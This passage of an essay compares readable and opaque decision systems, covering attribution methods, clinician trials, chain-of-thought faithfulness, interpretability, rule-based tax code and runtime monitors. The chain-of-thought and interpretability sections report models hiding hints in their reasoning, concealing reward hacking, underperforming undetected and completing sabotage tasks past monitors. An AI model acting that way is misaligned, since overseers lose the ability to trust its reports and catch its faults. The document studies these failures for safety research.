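Few studies have measured how many errors reviewers catch in practice, but the second Kenyan trial gives some reason for caution. The panel rated the language model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of the 1,000 red-alert cases it reviewed. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their choice was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. These clinicians were responding to an opaque model, so the trial does not show how often they would catch a readable system's errors. It does suggest that busy clinicians are poor judges of when to accept advice, even when it comes with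 a written rationale.

Management affects whether clinicians act on alerts. In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, almost as often as clinicians who could not see the alerts. This fell to 20 per cent after Penda made the tool more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. A hospital that relies on human review to justify a less accurate system therefore has to pay for that review and measure how well it works.

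### Other explanations for the preference

Even if the five premises were sound, these fields might use rule-based systems for other reasons.

The law fixes the formula for tax and benefits, so rules are also the most accurate method of calculating them. This may be why authorities use rules for these decisions, and they would do so even if they never had to explain one.

In aviation, the standards may influence the choice of software more than the reasoning behind them does. An applicant might choose conventional code simply because DO-178C offers an established way to get it approved. If this is the main reason, manufacturers should start using neural networks for more functions soon after a standard for machine learning takes effect, even though the networks will be no easier to read. Certifiers' acceptance of the unreadable ACAS X table suggests that they don't need readable rules when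 they have another accepted form of evidence.

Liability could also explain why hospitals prefer inspectable systems. A doctor who follows a published guideline can point to it if a patient sues, but she may not know who will pay if an opaque model was wrong. If so, hospitals would buy opaque systems more often once the makers agreed to cover the hospitals' losses. Under the five-premise argument, that promise would change little, because it does not help anyone check a decision.

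Many organisations also have working rule-based systems and staff who know how to maintain them, and replacing these systems would be expensive and risky. If this is why they keep them, old banks and hospitals should use more rules than new ones that do the same work. Penda, which opened in 2012, moved from decision trees to a language model in about four years, but it is only one company, and it also wanted wider coverage.

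Commercial interests can favour opaque models. Rudin points out that a company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but there is no obvious way to profit from a three-rule list that fits on a card. Readable models also take time and expertise that many organisations lack. Some opaque models may therefore be in use because somebody could sell them, so their market success is weak evidence that buyers do not care about reasons.

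These explanations overlap, and asking people why they prefer readable systems will not separate them, because "we need to be able to check it" is the respectable answer whichever explanation applies. Researchers could instead offer hospital buyers products that vary independently in accuracy, readability, regulatory approval and who pays for mistakes. If buyers would give up accuracy for readability even when a product is approved and its maker accepts liability, the argument from checking has some influence on them. Changes in standards and liability law would provide a second test, if someone records which systems organisations used beforehand.

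Such studies would explain the preference but not show whether it is wise. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign clinicians to a readable or an opaque advisory system for the same task, then count the errors that remain after review, including correct results that reviewers changed to incorrect ones. Neither the Swedish trial nor the Kenyan ones made that comparison. Drug dosing would be a good place to start, because both kinds of system can do it using facts already in the patient's record.

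## Explanations produced for neural models

A company that sells an opaque model can still supply an explanation with each output, such as a list of influential facts, a heat map over an X-ray or a paragraph of reasoning. Such an explanation can replace a rule-based system's trace only if it describes what produced the output, and would have been different if something else had produced it.

### How LIME and SHAP share out the credit

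*Feature attribution* methods score how much each input feature contributed to a particular prediction. One of the best known is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. As *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes it, LIME makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. It treats the features with the largest weights as important. LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any kind of model. But it picks the altered copies at random, so two runs on the same patient's data can give different weights.

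*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The players are the input facts and the payout is the prediction. Each fact receives its *Shapley value*, which is its average contribution when the program adds it to different combinations of the other facts. *IDP-PGFE* (2022), a paper on predicting disruptions in fusion reactors, warns against the common reading of this value as the drop in the prediction when that fact is removed.

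Suppose two programs watch for fever and a fast pulse. The both-signs rule outputs 1, an alert, only if the patient has both. The averaging rule counts each sign as 0 or 1 and outputs the average. The baseline for comparison is a patient with neither sign, for whom both programs output 0. For a patient with both signs, the Shapley value of fever is

φ(fever) = ½ × [f(fever only) − f(neither)] + ½ × [f(both) − f(pulse only)]

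where f is the program's output. The first bracket is what fever adds when it comes before the pulse, and the other is what it adds afterwards. Under the both-signs rule this gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Under the averaging rule it gives ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5. The calculation for the pulse is the same.

| | Both-signs rule | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Output when both signs are present | 1 | 1 |
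| Credit given to fever | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credit given to the fast pulse | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output when only one sign is present | 0 | 0.5 |

A doctor who sees the two credits of 0.5 cannot tell which rule the program uses, although the two rules give different results for a patient with only a fever. A trace of the rule that requires both signs would have listed both conditions.

LIME can have the same problem. If it gives equal weight to all four combinations of the two signs, it also assigns 0.5 to each sign under either rule. Its weighted sum then gives 0.75 for the patient with both signs, whereas the both-signs rule outputs 1. This error can help users notice that the weights don't fully describe the rule, but only if the software displays it.

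Further calculations can distinguish the two rules. For a patient who has only a fever, the fever's SHAP value is 0 under the both-signs rule and 0.5 under the averaging rule. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes an extension of SHAP for tree-based models that also estimates how facts interact. In this example, the interaction is f(both) − f(fever only) − f(pulse only) + f(neither), which is 1 for the both-signs rule and 0 for the averaging rule. But a record with 100 facts contains 4,950 pairs, which is too many interaction values for a doctor to read.

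Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations, so SHAP's general method approximates the values by assuming that the facts are independent and the model is linear. Neither assumption is safe in medicine, where age, blood pressure and kidney function are related. The values depend on the choice of baseline too. If the baseline patient already has a fever, the Shapley values for the both-signs rule attribute the result entirely to the pulse.

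*IDP-PGFE* notes that people can deliberately produce misleading SHAP explanations that hide a model's bias. One way is to build a model that recognises the artificial patients SHAP generates and applies a harmless rule to them, but applies a biased rule to real patients. An auditor should therefore be wary of attributions from a company with an interest in the result.

A simpler method is to remove the fever from the patient's record and run the model again. The new output, either 0 or 0.5, identifies the rule. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this kind of explanation in a case about credit assessment, where the account described how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation describes the model's real behaviour, but only for the changes that someone has tested.

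### Clinicians and a biased model

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reviewed how explanation methods can fail when a doctor is deciding about one patient. For example, a heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to fluid there or to the edge of the heart. Ghassemi and colleagues advised against requiring clinical models to be explainable, and preferred rigorous testing on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere.

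Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model, in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Without AI they were right 73 per cent of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations.

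| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered about 2.3 of the points of accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased model, with a margin of error from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without any AI.

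The explanations failed for a different reason from the one in the Shapley example. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians still followed the model, even though the evidence of a fault was on the screen. The university reports Jabbour's view that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. The clinicians reviewed cases on a computer, and they might have been more careful or more hurried with real patients.

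*To explain or not to explain?* also warns that clinicians may mistake an association for a cause. If an attribution method had reported that asthma lowered the pneumonia network's risk estimate, it would have described the network correctly but still misled a doctor about the effect of asthma.

Recent reviews are also critical of the current methods. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists unstable results, poor agreement with the model's actual logic and too little clinical testing. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* finds every approach somewhat unsatisfactory, but still argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial. That is a reasonable aim for research, but testing, which Ghassemi and colleagues prefer, looks like a sounder condition of approval, because a manufacturer could satisfy an explanation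 requirement with heat maps that help nobody. Separate test results for patients over 80 would probably have exposed the bias in Jabbour's study.

### Reasoning that a model writes down

Language models can explain their answers in words, and *reasoning models* write out their working before they answer. This *chain of thought* looks like a rule-based system's trace, and in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it records how the model reached its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion or a tag that seemed to contain the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

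*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned a hint it had been given 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account was not a sign of an honest one. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning disclosed this less than 2 per cent of the time.

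Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7 per cent of them. The rates for individual models ran from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models did not do consistently better. The type of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer earlier | 35.5% |
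| A professor supposedly believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag contains the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The hints models were most likely to leave out resemble notes doctors write in patients' records, such as a colleague's provisional diagnosis. A model that adopted such a diagnosis could produce an argument for it that looked independent, and the next doctor might treat that argument as a second opinion.

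The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, broader criteria for acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. A second method of judging the same 10,276 cases put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. Some answers may also have switched to the hinted option by chance, in which case the model had no influence to acknowledge.

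Users often see only the final answer, and a rough keyword count found hints acknowledged in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, since people also leave most of their working out of an answer. Still, it means a short rationale like the ones Penda's clinicians read may omit influences that appear in the model's reasoning.

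Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases in which a model gave the same answer to contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely so.

The results look better when researchers ask whether the text is useful to a reader. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured the *legibility* of the reasoning (whether a person can follow it) and its *coverage* (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. Legible, complete reasoning helps people catch mistakes, and a model may well depend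 more on its written working in a long problem than in a question with a hint. But an argument invented afterwards can also be legible and complete. REX, the program that built new arguments around an expert system's conclusions, might have scored well on both measures. Emmons and colleagues say that their measures do not replace tests of models that try to evade monitoring.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that in tests, monitors could learn less from Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, and in other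 tests Astra broke fewer security rules than Sol. The company concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". A design change could make it even less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, letting them do more work before writing anything. The safety experts it quotes feared that competitors would take the technique further, until none of a model's reasoning was readable, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

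### Comparing the account with the computation

Interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They replaced parts of the network with a substitute made of 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often match a concept people can name, such as Texas or high blood pressure. For each prompt, they mapped how the features influenced one another. They then suppressed some features in the original model to see whether its output changed as they expected from the map.

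Researchers asked a language model to add 36 and 59. The model worked along two paths at once. One used features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to get a sum near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to establish that the sum ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

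That description correctly proves that the answer is 95, and anyone can check it, but it does not describe what happened inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, while developing its own method for doing it. The difference is harmless as long as the sum is right. If the model regularly got some pair of last digits wrong, though, an engineer who believed the explanation about carrying would look for the fault in a step the model never performed.

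Other researchers have found that language models add in unexpected ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating those points. This may partly be the same method described in different terms, since a position on a helix can encode both a number's size and its last digit.

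A medical case comes closer to what a hospital would need. Lindsey and colleagues described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Its answer was visual disturbances. In the map, features for pregnancy and blood pressure activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned, and these activated features for its symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder disease, the other diagnosis it had represented.

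For this prompt, the explanation does what a trace should, because it identifies an intermediate step and changing that step changed the output. But the symptoms came straight from a textbook. In another case, a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the researchers could not tell from the map whether the model had weighed the two likely diagnoses against each other. They warn that these tools are not good enough for anyone to trust a model's medical answers without an expert. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they captured only a small part of the mechanism. Hospital records can run to thousands of words, and Anthropic says a person needs several hours to understand how the model handles a prompt of a few dozen.

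Anthropic has since tried to find out which parts of a model's internal activity can appear in its words. Its paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026) starts from the difference between thoughts that people can describe and processes, such as controlling posture, that they cannot. Bownds (2026) reports in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the researchers measured how each pattern of activity affects later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Most of the model's processing lies outside this set. The method could help an auditor find a concept that a model has represented but not mentioned. However, because the method uses averages, finding a concept does not establish what effect that concept had in a particular case.

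### What researchers cannot yet certify

A certifier or a court would want to know whether a description of a model's mechanism is complete and whether another analyst would arrive at the same one. *Circuits*, the parts of a network that researchers identify as producing a behaviour, are often incomplete and often differ between analysts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. It proposes stability guarantees, but a stable circuit could still omit part of the mechanism.

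*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that the evidence also changes depending on which reasonable analysis is chosen, and that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. This is awkward for a company that wants to file a circuit with a regulator, because an equally competent analyst could file a different one.

Some claims are also much easier to establish than others, as *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) explains. Researchers can certify that some circuit of at most five components is enough for a behaviour by producing one, but to certify that no smaller circuit is enough, they have to rule out every combination of four or fewer components. A network with 100 components has more than four million of these combinations. Safety claims usually resemble the harder kind, because a certifier wants to know that nothing in the network can suppress a warning, and understanding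 one path to the warning well doesn't establish that.

The same paper shows that two systems can behave identically in a test but work differently inside, as the two alert rules do for a patient with both signs. An internal measurement can distinguish the systems the paper studied even where their behaviour does not. That is a good reason to continue this research, though its successes have so far been limited. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of these successes come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that finding a mechanism and confirming that it causes a behaviour does not ensure that anyone can control the behaviour reliably.

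A complete map might not solve the problem either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that a useful explanation must be faithful to the computation, simple enough for people to inspect and valid beyond a few examples. A circuit can be faithful but too large for anyone to understand. XCON's 6,200 rules were similarly hard to understand as a whole, although an engineer could read each rule separately.

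### Explanations for engineers and for operators

Explanations that would be inadequate as a record of a decision can still help developers. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a program that sorted messages from two online discussion groups, one about Christianity and one about atheism, with 92.4 per cent accuracy. LIME removed words one at a time and showed that the program relied on a quirk of the data that would not help it with other texts, a flaw that was not apparent from the accuracy score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, reports that people without expertise in machine learning used the explanations to pick the classifier that would work better on new data and to greatly improve a poor one trained on the same collection of messages.

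Examining a model's internal workings can reveal faults that are not apparent from its answers. Researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit known biases in the *reward models* that score a language model's answers during training, and penalised it for mentioning them. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature linked to these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. One of the biases favoured poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed the related features, the probability that the model would begin such a verse fell from about 48 to 12 per cent. This was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew what they were looking for, but they could not have relied on the model to reveal its aim, since it had been trained not to.

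In both cases, the explanation gave someone an idea to test. An engineer who suspects that a network depends on the wrong feature can alter that feature, rerun the model on thousands of examples and drop the idea if the outputs stay the same. The clinicians in Jabbour's study assessed one patient at a time and could not run such a test.

In its *Concept Paper*, EASA puts the explanations it wants for engineers in the chapter on AI assurance, with the evidence about training, and those it wants for pilots in the chapter on human factors, with interface design and error management. This is better than a single requirement for "explainability", because an attribution that helps an engineer find a fault could distract a pilot who has ten seconds to act. A warning that current conditions lie outside those in which engineers tested the system may serve the pilot better.

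## Neural models combined with explicit rules

Because explanations of neural networks can be wrong or incomplete, some engineers limit what the network decides. They may use it only to extract information from the input, then apply written rules to reach a decision. They may let the network decide but add a simple monitor that takes over when the system nears a stated limit. Or they may prove in advance that the network's outputs meet a stated requirement for every input in a given range. Each approach lets people inspect a different part of the system.

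### A network that reads and rules that decide

A medical system from 2018 came close to this design, although it used no written rules. Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues, from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, divided the analysis of retinal scans between two networks. The first produced a map that labelled every point of the scan as a type of tissue, fluid or image fault. The second used only this map to produce a diagnosis and a referral decision, from "urgent" to "observation only". On scans from 997 patients, the system made the wrong referral decision in 5.5 per cent of cases. The two best of eight human experts, using the same scans, were wrong in 6.7 and 6.8 per cent.

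Using separate neural networks to map the tissue and recommend a referral made the system easier to repair. On scans from another manufacturer's machine, the error rate rose to 46.6 per cent. Retraining only the tissue-mapping network reduced it to 3.4 per cent. An eye doctor can compare the map with the scan to check whether the fluid is really there, but cannot follow how the second network gets from the map to a referral.

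Language models let researchers divide the work in the same way for text, with written rules in the second stage. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) had models turn descriptions of taxpayers into facts in Prolog, the language of the British Nationality Act program. A program then calculated the tax from these facts, using rules that people had written for parts of the US tax code. For comparison, the same models read the statutes and calculated the tax themselves. The models had probably seen some of these published test cases in training, so the researchers also changed the amounts in both the cases and the statutes.

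| Model | Model calculates: original cases | Model calculates: changed amounts | Rules calculate: original cases | Rules calculate: changed amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 82% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 54% | 83% | 84% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 66% | 83% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 73% | 88% | 81% |

The rules helped the weakest model most and usually made the results steadier when the law changed. OpenAI's o4-mini was one exception, falling from 85 to 70 per cent even with the rules. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether a section applies to someone, models did better without the rules. Gemini 3 Pro got 95 per cent of these right by itself and 87 per cent as a translator. Many of these questions need no arithmetic, so the rules help less, and a translation error can still make the answer wrong.

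### Four facts at 95 per cent

The human-written rules compute the right tax whenever they are given the right facts and the right question. The mistakes in the last two columns of the table therefore come from translating the cases into those facts and questions.

Small reading errors add up. Suppose a benefit decision depends on household size, wages, unemployment payments and place of residence, and a model reads each of these correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the model gets all four facts right in only 81 per cent of cases (0.95⁴), however sound the rules are. With ten facts, the figure is 60 per cent. To get all four right in 95 per cent of cases, the model would have to read each one correctly about 98.7 per cent of the time.

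Assuming that the errors are independent gives a figure close to the worst case. If the errors never coincided, all four facts would still be right in 80 per cent of cases. If they always occurred in the same badly scanned files, the figure would be 95 per cent. Some errors are also harmless, since a slightly wrong wage may still be below the income limit.

An official can compare each extracted fact with a payslip or a tenancy agreement, which takes far less time than deciding the case again. A missing fact is harder to notice. Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false, so if the model overlooks a disability that would raise the income limit, the rules will apply the ordinary limit without warning. The official can inspect the facts, the rules and every inference step, but cannot see why the model extracted the facts it did.

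The steps in the program are at least certain to be the ones that produced the answer, whereas a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, consider this a major advantage for taxpayers and auditors. They also let the system decline a case if its program failed to run or, in some versions, if two attempts gave different answers. They counted an answer as right only if it was correct to the nearest dollar.

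| What the system did with 100 tax cases | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 calculated the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 translated both the law and the facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 translated the facts, and people had written the rules | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 translated the facts, and the result had to match its own direct calculation | 47 | 0 | 53 |

In the last two rows, the model also received five similar cases that people had already translated. The last row has no errors, but a tax adviser would still have to handle more than half the cases.

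The number of errors is also a poor guide to their cost. Jurayj and colleagues charged the system for any tax it overpaid, added a 20 per cent penalty for large underpayments, and counted each declined case as $270, the average American's cost of filing. GPT-5 got 86 cases right and cost $15.78 per case, $13.50 of which came from the five cases it declined. GPT-4.1 got 87 right when it did not have to match a direct calculation, but it cost about $248 per case because some of its eight errors were very large. With so few errors, the margin of uncertainty is wide.

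### Translating the law as well

People wrote the tax rules that worked best in those tests, and writing such rules is slow and expensive. The US tax authority needed more than two years and $16 million to build its Direct File system. Language models could do some of that work, but GPT-5's results above suggest that translating the law is harder than translating the facts.

In early attempts, the model's accuracy depended heavily on the text it received. Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes experiments with GPT-4o, now an old model, on food-stamp rules in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. When it relied on its training alone, the model got none of the income and asset limits right. When the researchers supplied passages from official manuals, it got almost every rule right. One exception was how long a household in Georgia can receive benefits before renewing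 them, where the supplied material lacked the relevant passage and the model gave a wrong value.

*Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) turned US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code in Lean, a programming language that also supports mathematical proofs. Each box on a form had its own function. The system ran the code on example returns, compared every box with the correct value, and had its neural model rewrite only the functions that were wrong. The researchers then tested the finished code on returns that accountants had prepared separately.

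GPT-6 got 38 per cent of returns completely right when it calculated the tax directly, and 66 per cent when it could also search the web. When it translated the forms into code instead, the code got 95 per cent right on the first attempt and 100 per cent after repairs. The comparison may not be fair, because the percentages for the code appear to come from a set of 40 returns and those for direct calculation from a set of 50. With Claude Opus 5.5, repairing the code one box at a time worked less well than ordinary debugging of the whole program, reaching 85 per cent compared with 95 per cent.

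Code that gets a perfect score can still contain errors, because the test returns exercised only about 73 per cent of its branches. Proofs can find such errors. Han and colleagues picked 50 functions that Claude Opus 5.5 had written and tried to prove that each always gave the same result as a version written by people. They succeeded for 43. For the other seven, they found inputs on which the two versions differed. The model's version was wrong in six of these cases. In the seventh, the human-written version gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of $200,000.

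On the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5's code filled in 91 per cent of boxes correctly but got only 35 per cent of returns completely right, mainly because it had miscoded the line that calculates the refund. A programmer can correct every return that depends on that line by fixing it once.

Tax forms are an easy case because officials settle most questions of interpretation before printing them. *DeonticBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to airline baggage policies, state housing law and immigration decisions, where the answer may depend on weighing several factors. If a form is unlawful, code that matches it exactly can be unlawful too, so a lawyer still has to compare the rules with the statute.

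### Checking the reasons in a notice

A solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together, can also check reasons that somebody else has written. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) tests this on decisions about CalFresh, California's food-stamp programme. A language model translated the regulations and the reason in each decision notice into logic, and the solver looked for contradictions.

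In one case, a person living alone had $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, and San Diego County stopped their benefits because the total, $2,678.41, was above the $2,082 limit. The solver found the county's notice consistent with the regulation. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the regulation involved.

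Across 50 cases and their reversed versions, the solver gave the expected answer about 98 per cent of the time. But a reversed notice that gives excess income as the reason for *granting* benefits contains an unusually obvious mistake. A real notice is more likely to state the wrong income or overlook an exemption. The same model also translated the regulations and the notices, so if it misread a term the same way in both, the solver might not detect the error. An agency could still use the method as an inexpensive check before it posts a letter.

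### A monitor with a simple fallback

When nobody knows how to write rules for a task, such as steering by camera, engineers can still write a rule for when to stop trusting the neural network that performs it.

Lui Sha and colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s as the *Simplex architecture*. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. The complex controller operates the machine as long as the simple one could still bring it to safety. The switch gives control to the simple one just before that would become impossible. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controls had a backup based on the older control laws of the 747.

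The standards body ASTM International adapted the idea for aviation in F3269, first published in 2017 for drones and broadened in 2021. The standard adds a component that checks the sensor data before they reach the monitor and allows several fallbacks, such as climbing, circling or landing. Developers need strong evidence that the monitor, the switch and the fallbacks will work, since the aircraft relies on them when the complex function fails.

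A made-up example shows how the monitor decides. A neural network steers a drone towards a boundary that it must not cross. The drone flies at no more than 20 metres a second, and the fallback brakes at 4 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres.

Up to half a second may pass before the brakes take effect, which adds 10 metres, and the measured position may be wrong by 5 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch from the network to the fallback when the measured distance falls to 65 metres. When it switches, it records the distance, the speed and the limit.

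Suppose the network would have turned safely at 60 metres, as it does on most flights. The monitor cannot know that, so it interrupts a perfectly good manoeuvre. The engineers could set a different distance, but each choice has a cost:

| Measured distance at handover | Worst result if the network does not turn | Normal turn at 60 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 80 metres | Stops 15 metres before the boundary | Interrupted |
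| 65 metres | Stops at the boundary | Interrupted |
| 50 metres | Stops 15 metres beyond the boundary | Allowed |

Changing the threshold reduces needless takeovers only by causing more late ones, or the reverse. To reduce both, the engineers have to improve the equipment. If they cut the delay to a tenth of a second and the position error to 1 metre, the monitor can wait until 53 metres and the normal turn goes ahead.

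False alarms can also be frequent even when each check is very unlikely to cause one, because the monitor checks so often. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 an hour. If one check in a million wrongly triggers the fallback, this will happen about every 28 hours of flight. That may be tolerable if the fallback makes the drone hover, but not if it makes the drone land in a field.

Darren Cofer, a co-author of Bezzecchi's paper, and colleagues demonstrated the design in 2020 on a neural network that used a camera to keep an aircraft on the centreline while taxiing. They followed the first version of F3269 and used several kinds of monitor. In simulation, the system kept the aircraft safe even when the network was faulty. Measuring how often the design interrupts a network that is working well would require much longer trials.

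The longest experience comes from a system that monitors human pilots. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried software that continually calculates whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground by levelling its wings and pulling up. If the margin is almost gone, the software performs the manoeuvre itself. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing crashes, since pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them, so it acts very late. It has saved more than ten pilots. Preventing collisions between aircraft is harder than preventing collisions with the ground, which doesn't move and which the US military has mapped well.

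Investigators can inspect the limit, the readings that triggered a takeover and the logic of the fallback, but the monitor cannot show them why the network was heading for the boundary or whether its decisions within the limit were sensible. The monitor also works only for dangers that it can measure, and nobody can write a simple limit that detects a tumour missing from a radiology report. Ideally, the monitor has its own sensors. If it had used the same faulty sensor as MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, it would have received the same false reading.

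European regulators have not decided how much weight to give such monitors. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring run-time monitors and formal proofs as ways for applicants to show compliance. But it does not lower the required assurance level of a neural component merely because the component is part of a larger system. An applicant therefore cannot assume that a good monitor will make up for weak evidence about the network.

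### Proving properties of a network

Engineers can verify part of some networks' behaviour before the first flight. The best-known example is a neural version of ACAS Xu, the ACAS X system for drones, which advises them to turn left or right. ACAS Xu scores its possible advice using a table of about 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes.

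The networks only approximate the table, so some of their advice may differ from it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid called Safety Net, which is meant to save memory and still return correct data. One way to do this is to store the original entry wherever the network's answer would be wrong.

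In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks. Each network contains 300 units that pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A much smaller example with two such units shows how a proof works:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between 0 and 2. Testing a thousand values of x without finding a violation would not prove it. A proof can start with rough bounds. The first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so y is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. Splitting the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, gives a tighter bound. Below 1, the second term is zero and y equals x, which is at most 1. Above 1, y is x − (x − 1), which is always 1. The claim therefore holds for every value in the range.

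With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check. Reluplex treats most of the units as loosely constrained and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. The name comes from the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints that is unrelated to Sha's Simplex architecture.

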